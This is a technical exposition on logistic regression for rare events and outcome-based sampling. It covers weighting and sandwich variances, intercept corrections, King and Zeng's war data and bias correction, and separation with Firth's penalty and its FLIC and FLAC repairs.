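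The software makes this mistake because it relies on a shortcut. In ordinary maximum likelihood, the variance of the total score equals the average curvature of the log-likelihood, so the software needs to calculate only the curvature. A weight w multiplies a person's contribution to the curvature by w but multiplies the contribution to the variance of the score by w². The *sandwich variance* calculates the two separately. For a logistic model it is

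$$V=A^{-1}BA^{-1},\qquad A=\sum_i w_i\,\pi_i(1-\pi_i)\,x_ix_i^{\top},\qquad B=\sum_i w_i^2\,(y_i-\pi_i)^2\,x_ix_i^{\top}$$

where yᵢ is 1 for a bus rider and 0 for a driver, and xᵢ lists the person's predictors, with a 1 for the intercept. If all the weights are 100 times as large, A grows by a factor of 100 and B by a factor of 10,000, and the changes cancel. The planner gets 0.13 from either set of weights.

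King and Zeng tested both formulas on simulated samples of 1,000 records, of which about 2.8% were events. They discarded up to 90% of the non-events and weighted the rest. As they discarded more non-events, the ordinary standard errors became badly wrong, while the sandwich standard errors stayed close to the true values.

### The cost in precision

Weights make the sample represent the population, but they do not use all the information in the sample. A choice-based sample shows how predictors such as distance from a stop vary among riders and among drivers. To use this information fully, the analyst must also estimate how common each combination of predictors is in the population. Cosslett (1981), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Choice-Based Samples*, proposed an efficient method, meaning that no other well-behaved estimator is more precise in large samples. The method assigns an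 unknown probability to each sampled person's predictors and estimates these probabilities together with the model, which makes it very hard to compute.

Imbens (1992), in *An Efficient Method of Moments Estimator for Discrete Choice Models*, found an equally precise estimator that eliminates the unknown probabilities algebraically. He compared methods on simulated samples of 200 people, drawing 200 samples for each comparison. The slope estimates had these standard deviations:

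| Sample and method | Logistic, rarer choice 25% | Logistic, 10% | Probit, 25% | Probit, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, ordinary fit | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Equal numbers of each choice, weighted | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Equal numbers of each choice, Imbens's estimator | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

Weighting loses little precision when a quarter of the population makes the rarer choice. When only a tenth does, a weighted logistic fit needs about 1.4 times as many interviews as Imbens's estimator for the same precision, and a weighted probit fit needs about 2.1 times as many. The weighted probit slope was no more precise than one from a random sample, so weighting had cancelled the benefit of interviewing extra people who made the rarer choice. The calculated standard errors for that slope were also too small, averaging 0.30 when the actual spread was 0.42.

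The loss comes from people who made the common choice but resemble those who made the rare one. A driver who lives beside a bus stop and has no parking space at work tells the planner a lot about why people drive. The sample may include only a few such drivers, each with 19 times the weight of a bus rider, so chance differences among them strongly affect the slope.

For a logistic model, an analyst can avoid this loss without using Imbens's method. King and Zeng proved that his method reduces to an unweighted fit with an intercept correction when the correction uses the actual share of each choice in the sample. The intercept correction is therefore efficient if the logistic form is right.

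### Trains, cars and nested choices

Travel surveys often record choices among more than two alternatives. *Multinomial logit* extends logistic regression to these choices, with an intercept for every alternative except one, the reference. Sampling travelers by the alternative they chose then shifts only the intercepts. If an analyst omits one of these intercepts, its shift changes the slope estimates instead.

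Bierlaire, Bolduc and McFadden (2006), in *The estimation of Generalized Extreme Value models from choice-based samples*, tested a model without this property. They started from a real Swiss survey about a proposed high-speed train, called Swissmetro, and simulated a population of 507,600 travellers. They then drew samples of 5,000:

| | Population | Sample | Manski–Lerman weight |
|---|---|---|---|
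| Ordinary train | 13.4% | 60% | 0.22 |
| Swissmetro | 60.3% | 20% | 3.02 |
| Car | 26.3% | 20% | 1.31 |

Under multinomial logit, this sampling would lower the intercepts for cars and Swissmetro by 1.77 and 2.60, respectively, relative to the ordinary train. But Bierlaire and colleagues generated the choices from a *nested logit* model, which allows some alternatives, here the ordinary train and the car, to be closer substitutes than others. In that model, the intercepts also affect the terms that describe substitution within the pair, while the sampling shift does not, so changing the intercepts cannot account for the shift. When they fitted the nested model without weights to 100 samples, most of the estimates differed significantly from the true values.

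They added terms for the sampling shifts and estimated them from the data, which does not require knowing the population shares. This recovered every parameter except the Swissmetro intercept, which the model cannot separate from its sampling shift. The method can separate the car intercept from its sampling shift only because the nested form makes them act differently. If that form is wrong, or the two nested alternatives are hardly closer substitutes than any others, the result is unreliable. A planner who knows the population shares can use weights instead.

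### Oatmeal and a rare disease

The intercept correction is efficient if the logistic form is right. Fithian and Hastie constructed an example to show what can happen when it is wrong. One person in ten has a family history of a rare disease, and half of all people eat oatmeal, whatever their family history. Oatmeal raises the risk for people with a family history and lowers it for everyone else:

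| True log-odds of disease | No family history | Family history |
|---|---|---|
| No oatmeal | −5 | −4 |
| Oatmeal | −10 | −1 |

The analyst fits a logistic model with one slope for oatmeal and one for family history. The model is misspecified because it gives oatmeal the same effect on everyone's log-odds.

The model gives oatmeal a slope of +1.4 (an odds ratio of about 4) when fitted to the whole population, but −0.83 (an odds ratio of 0.44) when fitted to equal numbers of cases and controls. Oatmeal appears harmful in the first analysis and protective in the second, and a larger sample would not resolve the contradiction. The slope depends on the number of controls per case. It is −0.09 with two and +0.66 with five.

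A logistic fit is most sensitive to people whose probability of disease, p, is near one half, because each group's influence is roughly proportional to its size multiplied by p(1 − p). In the population, people with a family history account for 78% of the total influence, mainly because the oatmeal eaters among them have a 27% risk. Balanced sampling adds about 4.0 to everyone's log-odds. Among sampled oatmeal eaters with a family history, 95% are then cases, so p(1 − p) is small. Among sampled people with neither oatmeal nor a family history, 28% are cases, so p(1 − p) is larger. The share of influence from people with a family history falls to 32%, and the fitted slope mostly reflects people without one.

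Correcting the intercept does not repair the predicted risks:

| | True risk | Population fit | Balanced sample, intercept corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No family history, no oatmeal | 0.67% | 0.14% | 0.45% |
| No family history, oatmeal | 0.005% | 0.54% | 0.20% |
| Family history, no oatmeal | 1.8% | 6.6% | 26.3% |
| Family history, oatmeal | 26.9% | 22.1% | 13.5% |
| Everyone | 1.74% | 1.74% | 2.28% |

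The fit to the balanced sample assigns the highest risk to the wrong group and overstates the overall risk by almost a third. Weighting the same sample would produce the population fit, which gets both right.

### Is the population's best fit worth having?

Yu Xie and Charles Manski argued for weighting in 1989. No logistic model with two slopes can reproduce the four risks in the oatmeal example, but one fits the population best, in the sense that it makes the population's outcomes most probable. Weighted estimates converge to that model whatever the ratio of controls to cases. Fithian and Hastie also treat it as the right target. They argue that some misspecification is unavoidable, since a model with 1,000 predictors would need 500,500 more terms just to include their squares and pairwise products. They add that the population fit is most accurate where probabilities are not negligible,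 which is often the accuracy that doctors and advertisers need.

The opposing argument is that the best approximation may not be worth estimating, because someone who wants to know what oatmeal does learns little from it. In a population of 100,000, the population fit predicts 242 cases among oatmeal eaters with no family history, but only two would occur. Its positive slope has the wrong sign for nine people in ten. The slope also depends on how common a family history is. If 1% of people had one instead of 10%, and oatmeal had the same effects, the best-fitting slope would be −0.95.

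The choice therefore depends partly on how the analyst will use the model. A planner who needs to forecast bus use in her own city has good reason to prefer the population fit, because it reproduces the city's total number of riders and the average of each predictor among them. Weighting does not correct the model's form, however, so she needs a model whose form is close to the truth if she wants to apply the slope in another city or interpret it as the effect of living near a stop.

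Sample size matters too, because weighting replaces a bias with extra variance. In Imbens's logistic simulation with a 10% share, weighting added 0.25² − 0.21², or about 0.018, to the variance of the slope. If misspecification left these variances about the same, weighting would reduce the average squared error only when the unweighted slope converged to a value more than about 0.14 from the population's. With 2,000 interviews instead of 200, the extra variance would be a tenth as large and the threshold would fall to about 0.04. With 20,000, it would be about 0.01.

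King and Zeng, citing 1986 work by Scott and Wild, say the loss of precision can be seen in small samples but is not large. That fits Imbens's results for the 25% share better than those for the 10% share. King and Zeng recommend the intercept correction to researchers who are confident in their model, and they recommend weighting, with some further corrections, to those who are not.

An analyst who knows the population shares can fit the model with and without weights. If the logistic form is right, the two sets of slopes should differ only by chance. A larger gap, such as the one between +1.4 and −0.83, suggests that the model is wrong, and the analyst can look for what is missing. In the oatmeal example, the missing term is an interaction between oatmeal and family history. Once the model includes it, both methods give a slope for oatmeal of −5 for people without a family history and +3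 for people with one.

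## Wars between states, and the correction for few events

Weighting and the intercept correction both return a sample's estimates to the population's scale, but neither removes the error caused by having few events. King and Zeng studied both this error and the sampling problem, using data on war. Their data set has 303,814 records, one for each pair of countries in each year since the Second World War. The two countries were at war in 1,042 of these records, or 0.34%.

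They claimed that researchers need not collect most of the peaceful pairs. They also claimed that logistic regression underestimates the probability of a rare event in such data, even when researchers collect every pair.

### Leaving out peaceful pairs

Most pairs of countries, such as Burkina Faso and St Lucia, have little to do with each other and almost no chance of fighting. Researchers had collected data on all the pairs because they feared having too few wars to study, but with so many pairs they could make only a few crude measurements of each. Some kept only "politically relevant" pairs, such as neighbours or pairs that include a major power. That changes the question, because a finding about neighbours may not hold for all countries.

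King and Zeng advise collecting every war and a random sample of peaceful pairs. If a peaceful pair costs about as much to code as a war, they would rarely collect more than two to five per war. They also suggest working in stages. The researcher starts with equal numbers, looks at the confidence intervals, and draws more peaceful pairs until the intervals are narrow enough. (Drawing more until a result becomes statistically significant would be a different rule, and would produce false findings.) For their data, the options are:

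| Peaceful pairs per war | Records to code | Saving | Standard error, relative to the full data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,084 | 99.3% | 1.41 |
| 2 | 3,126 | 99.0% | 1.22 |
| 5 | 6,252 | 97.9% | 1.09 |
| All | 303,814 | 0% | 1.00 |

The standard errors follow from the rule for controls per case, assuming the predictors have weak effects. King and Zeng put the saving at up to 99% of the variable costs, which exclude writing the coding rules and training the coders because those cost the same either way. A researcher could spend the money saved on measuring something harder, such as how each country's leaders saw the other.

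King and Zeng made the same case in a companion article in *International Organization*, *Explaining Rare Events in International Relations* (2001), using real conflict data. They report that, with the right corrections, researchers could delete nearly 300,000 records without conflict and change their substantive conclusions only slightly.

Conflict data suit the case-control design better than hospital data do, because historians have listed the wars, anyone can list the pairs of countries, and the investigator alone decides which peaceful pairs to include. But the sample is unsuitable for some other questions, such as whether allies tend to have similar governments. Simply tabulating the sampled pairs could mislead, because pairs at war are overrepresented and might make up half the sample.

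### Why few events distort the coefficients

King and Zeng give an intuitive explanation of the second claim. They place every pair of states on a line by how tense its relations are, with peaceful pairs mostly on the left and warring pairs mostly on the right. With hundreds of thousands of peaceful pairs, we can estimate very precisely how far right they extend. Five wars are too few to estimate well how far left the warring pairs extend, because the least tense of five is nearly always tenser than the least tense war that could happen. The point that best separates the two groups therefore falls too far to the right, and the model underestimates the probability of war.

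The bias also appears in a model with no predictors, because the logarithm is concave. Suppose we expect five events, and one sample has two while another has eight. The average count is five, but the average of ln 2 and ln 8 is ln 4. The intercept is close to the logarithm of the count minus a constant, so it is too low on average.

King and Zeng estimate the bias with a formula from a 1989 textbook by McCullagh and Nelder:

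$$\text{bias}(\hat\beta)=(X^\top WX)^{-1}X^\top W\xi,\qquad \xi_i=Q_{ii}\left(\hat\pi_i-\tfrac12\right)$$

Here X has one row of predictors for each record, W is a diagonal matrix with entries π̂ᵢ(1 − π̂ᵢ), and Qᵢᵢ is the estimated variance of record i's log-odds. The calculation is a weighted least-squares regression with ξ as the outcome. Subtracting the result from the fitted coefficients gives the corrected ones, β̃. King and Zeng also derived a version for weighted fits and wrote a program, ReLogit, that applies the corrections.

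To show what drives the bias, they simplified the formula for a model with one predictor whose slope is already known. If π̄ is the average probability of an event in n records, the bias in the intercept is roughly

$$\frac{\bar\pi-0.5}{n\bar\pi(1-\bar\pi)}\approx-\frac{1}{2\times\text{number of events}}$$

The approximation on the right holds for rare events because π̄ − 0.5 is then close to −0.5, 1 − π̄ is close to 1, and nπ̄ is the expected number of events.

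| Events | Approximate bias in the intercept | Standard error, with no predictors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.10 | 0.45 |
| 20 | −0.025 | 0.22 |
| 200 | −0.0025 | 0.07 |
| 1,042 | −0.0005 | 0.03 |

A bias of −0.10 makes the odds about 10% too low, and a bias of −0.0005 makes them 0.05% too low. Even with five events, the bias is less than a quarter of the standard error. King and Zeng call the short formula very rough, and it can greatly underestimate the bias when the model also includes slopes.

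### Averaging over uncertain coefficients

King and Zeng's other adjustment concerns the step from coefficients to probabilities. When a probability is below one half, the logistic curve bends upwards, so raising the log-odds by some amount adds more to the probability than lowering them by the same amount takes away. They argue that a prediction should average over the plausible values of the coefficients instead of using only the best estimate. An analyst can do this by drawing many sets of coefficients at random from their estimated distribution and averaging the resulting probabilities, or can use an approximation:

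$$\Pr(Y=1)\approx\tilde\pi+C,\qquad C=(0.5-\tilde\pi)\,\tilde\pi\,(1-\tilde\pi)\;x\,V(\tilde\beta)\,x^\top$$

π̃ is the probability calculated from the corrected coefficients, x is the row of predictors, and xV(β̃)xᵀ is the variance of the log-odds.

Suppose a pair of countries has an estimated 1% probability of war, and the log-odds have a standard error of 0.5. The variance is 0.25, so C is 0.49 × 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.25, or 0.0012. Adding C raises the probability to 1.12%. Raising and lowering the log-odds by one standard error gives probabilities of 1.64% and 0.61%, which also average 1.12%.

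### King and Zeng's simulations

To see how much difference the two corrections make together, King and Zeng simulated data with one normally distributed predictor and a slope of 1. They varied the number of records from 100 to 20,000 and the intercept from −7 upwards, and generated 1,000 data sets for each combination. For each data set they compared ordinary logistic regression with their own method in two ways. They took the largest difference between the predicted probabilities at 31 values of the predictor, and the difference in the relative risk between predictor values of 1 and −1. The results below are in order of the expected number of events:

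| Expected events | Records | Share of events | Largest difference in risk (percentage points) | Difference in relative risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 500 | 1.1% | 4 | 332 |
| 11 | 1,000 | 1.1% | 3 | 173 |
| 14 | 500 | 2.8% | 3 | 128 |
| 22 | 2,000 | 1.1% | 2 | 78 |
| 28 | 1,000 | 2.8% | 2 | 63 |
| 30 | 20,000 | 0.15% | 1.8 | 54 |
| 56 | 2,000 | 2.8% | 1 | 28 |

These differences look enormous, partly because of the scale. King and Zeng express a risk ratio of r as an increase of 100(r − 1)%, so 128 points is a change of 1.28 in the ratio. The true ratio in that simulation was about 7, so the change is about 18%. They illustrate the difference with an estimated increase of 10% becoming 128%, but no effect in the simulation was that weak. A change of 18% would still matter beside many published findings on war, where increases in risk of under 25% are common, but a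 study with 14 events could not reliably detect an effect that small. The largest differences in risk come from a search over predictor values from −5 to 5, and almost no record would have a value near either end.

The bias also appears in the simulations King and Zeng used to test standard errors for weighted fits. The ordinary intercept was too low and the slope too high, and both errors grew as they discarded more of the non-events. The corrected coefficients stayed close to the true values.

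### The number of events

Allison (2012), in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, agreed with King and Zeng's account of the problem but thought many readers had misunderstood it. He wrote that the number of events matters, not their share. Twenty events in 1,000 records are a problem, 200 in 10,000 may be enough, and 2,000 in 100,000 are plenty, although the share is 2% each time. Even in 100,000 records, having only 20 events can produce substantial bias.

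King and Zeng's own results support him. In the table above, the difference in relative risk roughly halves whenever the number of events doubles, whatever the share. If that pattern continued to 1,042 events, the difference would be under two percentage points.

Each record contributes π(1 − π) to the information about the intercept, where π is the probability of the event in that record. When events are rare, this is almost π, so the total is close to the expected number of events. The 303,814 records on war contribute about 1,038 in total. If war and peace were equally likely in each record, 4,154 records would contribute as much.

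Leitgöb (2013), in *The Problem of Modeling Rare Events in ML-based Logistic Regression*, ran simulations that separate the count from the share. He used one predictor with a true slope of 2 and 10,000 repetitions for each design:

| Events | Records | Average error in the ordinary intercept | Average slope, ordinary | Average slope, King and Zeng |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 | −0.05 | 2.04 | 2.00 |
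| 50 | 1,000 | −0.05 | 2.03 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 5,000 | −0.04 | 2.01 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 1,000 | −0.30 | 2.10 | 1.99 |
| 5 | 500 | −0.80 | 2.29 | 1.94 |
| 5 | 100 | −0.78 | 2.45 | 1.90 |

With 50 events, a tenfold change in the number of records hardly changes the bias. With five events in 100 records, the error in the intercept is about eight times what the short formula gives.

A common rule is to have at least ten events per predictor. Leitgöb (2019), in *Analysis of Rare Events*, traces it to simulations from 1996 and cites later work in which five to nine were usually enough. But other simulations showed substantial bias even above ten when predictors had strong effects or were closely correlated. He concludes that no fixed minimum is safe, and recommends simulating data like those the study expects to collect.

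The total of 1,042 records can also exaggerate how much information the data contain. A war that lasts three years adds three records, and a war between two alliances adds one for every pair of opponents, but the likelihood treats these records as independent. If only five of the records involved two democracies, an estimate for democracies would depend on those five.

### Corrections that overshoot

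In Leitgöb's last row, King and Zeng's correction also goes too far, lowering the average slope from 2.45 to 1.90. His later review finds slight to moderate overcorrection in samples of up to 1,000 records if events make up 1% or less, and in samples of up to 100 if they make up 10% or less. David Firth's penalised likelihood method, which builds the correction into the fitting, gave an average slope of 2.00 in the hardest design. King and Zeng had found that the two methods' results were almost always within half a percent of each other, but they differ more with so few events. In the teaching handout *Analyzing Rare Events with Logistic Regression*, Williams (2018) prefers Firth's method and calls ReLogit a very old program that he would probably not use.

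A more basic problem with averaging over uncertainty is that ordinary logistic regression makes two errors that partly cancel. Its estimated log-odds are too low on average, but the curve that converts log-odds to probabilities bends upward when events are rare, so the average predicted probability is higher than the probability at the average log-odds. In a model with only an intercept, the errors cancel exactly, because the predicted probability is the observed share of events, which is unbiased. If there are five events in 100,000 records, the ordinary fit predicts five. Correcting the intercept raises the prediction to about 5.5, and adding C raises it to about 6.

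King and Zeng acknowledged that π̃ is already too high by about C on average, so subtracting C would give a nearly unbiased estimate. They added C anyway because this gave the smallest root mean squared error, a measure that combines bias and variance, in their simulations. The gain appeared at high values of the predictor, while the methods performed about equally well at low values.

Firth's method also makes the predicted probabilities of rare events too high. Puhr and colleagues, in *Firth's logistic regression with rare events* (2021), point out that it reduces the bias in the coefficients but pulls the predictions towards one half, more strongly the rarer the event. With five events in 100,000 records and no predictors, it predicts about 5.5 events. The paper proposes two modifications that make the predictions unbiased, one of which adjusts the intercept after fitting.

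### When the correction changes a conclusion

King and Zeng expected their methods to matter most with fewer than a few thousand records and events in under 5% of them. The number of events is a more reliable guide. A study with 4,000 records and events in 4% of them has 160 events and probably needs no correction, while one with 100,000 records and 20 events may need it. Allison told a reader with 760 events in 84,361 records that either ordinary regression or Firth's method would be fine, and told another, who had two events in 214 records, that nothing useful was possible.

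Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) examined rare-events bias as one of four possible reasons their estimate of Covid-19 antibody prevalence in an Australian city fell as they added predictors.

For the 1,042 wars, the corrections change the overall probability by about a thousandth of its value. They can change a decision when events are few and the estimate is close to a threshold. Suppose a government will act if a risk exceeds 1%, and it has seen five events in 555 records. The ordinary estimate is 0.90%. Correcting the intercept raises it to 0.99%, and averaging over uncertainty raises it to 1.09%. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.1%, so the true risk could be on either side of the threshold. With 500 events in 55,500 records, the same two steps would raise the estimate only from 0.901% to 0.903%.

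## Endometrial cancer, and estimates that run to infinity

When events are few, logistic regression tends to exaggerate its slopes, and sometimes it has no finite estimate. Heinze and Schemper (2002), in *A Solution to the Problem of Separation in Logistic Regression*, met this problem in data on 79 patients with endometrial cancer, which starts in the lining of the womb. The outcome was a high-grade tumour (grade III or IV, according to *endo*, the documentation for one copy of the data). The predictors were neovascularization (the growth of new blood vessels), the pulsatility index of the uterine artery, which describes its blood flow, and the height of the endometrium. Every patient with neovascularization had a high-grade tumour.

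### A likelihood with no peak

The slope for neovascularization affects only the patients who have it. Since all of them had high-grade tumours, raising the slope makes their outcomes more probable and leaves everyone else's unchanged. For a patient whose log-odds would otherwise be zero:

| Slope | Probability of a high-grade tumour | Contribution to the log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −0.69 |
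| 5 | 99.3% | −0.0067 |
| 10 | 99.995% | −0.000045 |
| 18.19 | 99.9999987% | −0.000000013 |

The log-likelihood keeps rising, by smaller and smaller amounts, so no finite slope maximizes it. The odds ratio in the DES study was infinite for the same reason.

Statisticians call this pattern *separation*. Albert and Anderson proved in 1984 that a logistic regression without redundant predictors can have an infinite estimate only if the data are separated. Separation is *complete* if some weighted sum of the predictors, including the intercept, is positive for every event and negative for every non-event. It is *quasi-complete* if the sum can also be zero for some records. In the cancer data, a weight of 1 on neovascularization and 0 on everything else gives a sum of 1 for patients who have it and 0 for the rest, so the separation is quasi-complete. Often only a combination of predictors separates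 the outcomes, and the separation is then not visible in a simple table.

Software searches for the maximum in steps and stops when the log-likelihood hardly changes. In the R Project's guide to *detectseparation*, a package that checks for the problem, the reported slope for these data is 18.19 (an odds ratio of about 79 million), with a standard error of 1,716. The slope and standard error both depend on when the search stopped. The p-value is 0.99, so a reader who trusted it would conclude that neovascularization is unrelated to grade.

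*Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (Kosmidis and Firth, 2018) reports the same absurdity in basketball results. The Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of their games and the San Antonio Spurs had won 13 of 17, yet the standard test showed no evidence that the teams differed in ability, and the software gave no warning.

A very large standard error is a useful sign that an estimate is infinite. *Evaluating variable selection methods for multivariable regression models*, a 2024 protocol for a simulation study, relies on this check. The R package *detectseparation* can also use linear programming to find infinite estimates before the model is fitted.

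### Firth's penalty

Heinze and Schemper recognized that Firth's 1993 method for reducing bias also deals with separation. The method maximizes

$$\tilde\ell(\beta)=\ell(\beta)+\tfrac12\ln\left|X^\top WX\right|$$

where ℓ(β) is the ordinary log-likelihood and W again has entries πᵢ(1 − πᵢ). The matrix XᵀWX is the information matrix, and its determinant measures how much information the data hold about all the coefficients together. As the slope for neovascularization grows, π(1 − π) shrinks towards zero for every patient who has it. The determinant shrinks too, and its logarithm falls without limit. At some point the penalty costs more than the likelihood gains.

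Kosmidis and Firth proved that the resulting estimates are always finite if no predictor is redundant. They also showed that the determinant is largest when every probability is one half, so the penalty pulls predictions toward that value.

Setting the slope of the penalised log-likelihood to zero gives the modified score equation:

$$\sum_i\left[y_i-\pi_i+h_i\left(\tfrac12-\pi_i\right)\right]x_i=0$$

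Ordinary maximum likelihood has only the yᵢ − πᵢ term. The *leverage* hᵢ measures how strongly record i affects its own fitted probability, and the leverages add up to the number of coefficients. Hashibe, Hongo and Shinozaki (2026), in *Caveats on Using Firth's Penalization in the Model‐Based Regression Standardization*, explain the extra term as added data. Each record gains two copies with the same predictors, one an event and one a non-event, each with weight hᵢ/2. If ten patients had neovascularization, all of them high-grade, and the model had no other predictors, the copies would add half a high-grade patient and half a low-grade patient. The fitted probability of high-grade disease for this group would be 10.5/11, or 95%, instead of 100%.

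For the 79 patients, Firth's method gives a slope of 2.93 with a standard error of 1.55, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 19. The slope for endometrium height changes only from −2.90 to −2.60.

### Intervals after the penalty

The usual *Wald interval*, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from −0.11 to 5.97 and includes zero. Heinze and Schemper often preferred a *profile-likelihood interval*. For each candidate slope, the software finds the highest penalised log-likelihood it can reach by varying the other coefficients. It keeps the slope if twice the drop from the overall maximum is at most 3.84. The interval can extend further on the side where the data constrain the slope less.

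Siino, Fasola and Muggeo, in *Inferential tools in penalized logistic regression for small and sparse data*, dispute that this is the best choice. They compared methods on 46 patients with a bone cancer, in whom one tissue feature separated the outcomes:

| Method, all with Firth's penalty | 95% interval for the slope |
|---|---|
| Wald, usual standard error | −5.50 to 0.58 |
| Wald, sandwich standard error | −4.64 to −0.29 |
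| Profile likelihood | −7.36 to −0.19 |
| Score | −4.80 to −0.10 |

The score interval tests each candidate slope by how steep the penalised log-likelihood is there. In simulations with 20 records, a yes-or-no predictor and a true slope of 1.5, it contained the true slope 95.5% of the time and had an average width of 4.3. The profile interval contained it 97.6% of the time but was wider, averaging 6.1. Both improve on the usual Wald interval, which misses the association in the bone-cancer data.

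Separated data are compatible with any slope above a certain size, so any finite upper limit these methods give comes from the penalty rather than the data. Kosmidis and Firth point out that with given predictors only a finite number of data sets can occur, so there are only finitely many possible Wald or profile intervals. If the true slope is large enough, none of these intervals contains it.

### Half an event in each cell

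Heinze's lecture slides use a small example to show how the penalty affects predictions. Group A has 44 non-events and one event, and group B has four non-events and one event. The odds ratio is 11.

With two groups and one slope, the determinant is the product of the groups' information, n_Aπ_A(1 − π_A) × n_Bπ_B(1 − π_B). Half its logarithm therefore adds ½ ln π + ½ ln(1 − π) for each group. Half an event and half a non-event would add the same amount to the log-likelihood. With these halves added to the counts, the odds ratio becomes (1.5 × 44.5)/(4.5 × 1.5), or 9.89, and the average predicted probability rises from 0.04 to 0.054.

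Adding a half to each count increases the one event by 50% but the 44 non-events by only about 1%. When events are rare and the model has an intercept, the modified score equation implies that predicted events exceed observed events by about half the number of coefficients. With 20 observed events and ten coefficients, the model would predict about 25.

Puhr and colleagues' first repair, Firth's logistic regression with intercept correction (*FLIC*), keeps Firth's slopes and re-estimates the intercept by ordinary maximum likelihood, so that the predictions add up to the observed number of events. This matches the predictions to the share of events in the sample, not in the population, so it does not correct for sampling by outcome.

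The second repair, *FLAC*, works on the added copies. It fits an ordinary weighted regression to the original records and their copies, with an extra predictor that is 1 for copies and 0 for originals. The extra predictor absorbs the copies' higher share of events, and the analyst sets it to zero when making predictions. In the example, the four methods give:

| Method | Risk in group A | Risk in group B | Average risk | Odds ratio |
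|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 2.2% | 20.0% | 4.0% | 11.0 |
| Firth | 3.3% | 25.0% | 5.4% | 9.9 |
| FLIC | 2.3% | 19.1% | 4.0% | 9.9 |
| FLAC | 2.7% | 15.6% | 4.0% | 6.6 |

Both repairs restore the average. FLAC also changes the slope, and here it draws the groups closer together.

### Tests on rare outcomes

In 2026, Hashibe and colleagues tested how well the repairs estimate average risks with and without an exposure. They simulated data sets of 500 or 2,500 people, with ten yes-or-no confounders and an exposure that 10% of people had. The share of people who had the event ranged from 0.5% to 20%, and they repeated each design 1,000 times.

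With 2,500 people and events in 0.5% of them, separation occurred in 24% of data sets when the variables underlying the confounders were uncorrelated, in 83% when their correlation was 0.25, and in 90% when it was 0.5. In the two correlated designs, Firth's method overstated the average risks by 50% to 95%. We should expect most of this error from the score equation. With 12.5 expected events and 12 coefficients, the method should predict about six events too many, an excess of 48%. FLIC and FLAC had smaller errors.

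Maximum likelihood was off by 10% to 45% in the minority of data sets where it produced an estimate. Separated data sets tend to have fewer events, so leaving them out probably raised its average estimate. For the logarithm of the risk ratio, the error was at most about 3% for every regression method that adjusted for the confounders directly. Firth's penalty is therefore much safer for estimating risk ratios than for estimating risks.

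The same team studied infections after 2,717 joint operations in Japan. There were only 15 infections, or 0.55%, and maximum likelihood failed once the model included a long list of confounders:

| Method | Risk if everyone smoked | Risk if nobody smoked | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firth | 2.5% | 0.8% | 3.3 (1.1 to 9.6) |
| FLIC | 1.6% | 0.5% | 3.3 (0.8 to 13.3) |
| FLAC | 1.3% | 0.5% | 2.6 (0.7 to 9.5) |

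Firth's risks are inconsistent with the data. If smoking raises the risk, the infection rate in a hospital population without smokers should be below the observed 0.55%, but Firth's method puts it at 0.8%. Firth's interval for the ratio is also the only one that excludes 1, so whether a paper reports an effect could depend on the choice of method.

### Other penalties and exact regression

Firth's penalty is the logarithm of the *Jeffreys prior*. In Bayesian statistics, a *prior* is a distribution for the coefficients before the analyst sees the data. Other priors also keep estimates finite. The log-F(1,1) prior adds ½β − ln(1 + e^β) to the log-likelihood for each slope β. This is equivalent to adding one record, half event and half non-event, whose log-odds are β alone. The prior puts 95% of its probability on odds ratios between 1/648 and 648. Analysts usually leave the intercept out of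 this penalty, so the average prediction still equals the observed share of events. In the 50-person example, this prior reduces the odds ratio to 5.0, which is closer to 1 than Firth's estimate.

A Cauchy prior has heavier tails, so it allows very large effects. With the common scale of 2.5, the central 95% of its probability lies between log odds ratios of about −32 and 32.

*Ridge regression* subtracts a multiple of the sum of the squared slopes from the log-likelihood. The analyst has to choose the multiple, usually by testing predictions on records held out of the fit. With only a handful of events, each held-out part may contain one or none. Ridge can still be sensible for prediction, but it biases the slopes towards zero by design, which is awkward when the study aims to estimate a slope.

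*Exact logistic regression* avoids large-sample approximations. It holds fixed the totals that determine the other coefficients and lists every arrangement of outcomes with those totals. In the 50-person example, if group made no difference, the chance that at least one of the two events fell in group B would be 19%, so the odds ratio of 11 is weak evidence of a difference. The method suits data with a few yes-or-no predictors. With continuous predictors, such as those in the cancer data, the observed arrangement may be almost the only one with the same totals.

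In *Bias-reduced and separation-proof conditional logistic regression with small or sparse data sets*, Heinze and Puhr (2010) compared the exact approach with a version of Firth's penalty for matched studies. In their small-sample simulations, the penalised estimates of the log odds ratio were almost unbiased, while those from the exact software showed some bias.

### Is there enough data?

One objection to all these methods is that they produce a plausible-looking estimate even when the study may be too small to support one. *An investigation of penalization and data augmentation to improve convergence* gives two main causes of separation, strong effects and too little information. Rahman and Sultana (2017), in *Performance of Firth-and logF-type penalized methods in risk prediction*, add that separation can occur even in a large sample if there are enough strong predictors.

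Separation with only 12 events is poor evidence of an effect. If 10% of people have an exposure that doesn't affect risk, all 12 events will occur in unexposed people about 28% of the time. With 44 events, this would happen only about 1% of the time.

Meeting the traditional rule of ten events per predictor does not prevent separation. The deviance in the R output implies that the rarer grade in the cancer data had 30 patients, exactly ten for each of the three predictors, yet the data are separated. Van Smeden and colleagues argued in 2016 that the rule has no rationale. In simulations meant to find a better minimum, one infinite slope makes the average slope infinite. Researchers must either drop the separated data sets or include whatever number the software stopped at, and the choice can affect the minimum they recommend.

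Hashibe and colleagues mention that merging categories or omitting predictors can avoid separation but may introduce other biases. Neovascularization may be the best predictor in the cancer model, so it seems better to keep it, report the penalised estimate with its interval, and state that no patient with neovascularization had a low-grade tumour.

### The order of corrections in an enriched sample

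Separation can occur in an enriched sample even when it is absent from the population. Suppose one non-case in 1,000 has a certain feature. A random sample of 1,000 controls has a 37% chance of including nobody with it, and if that happens while some cases have the feature, the estimated slope is infinite. With 5,000 controls the chance falls to 0.7%, so the remedy here is to collect more controls.

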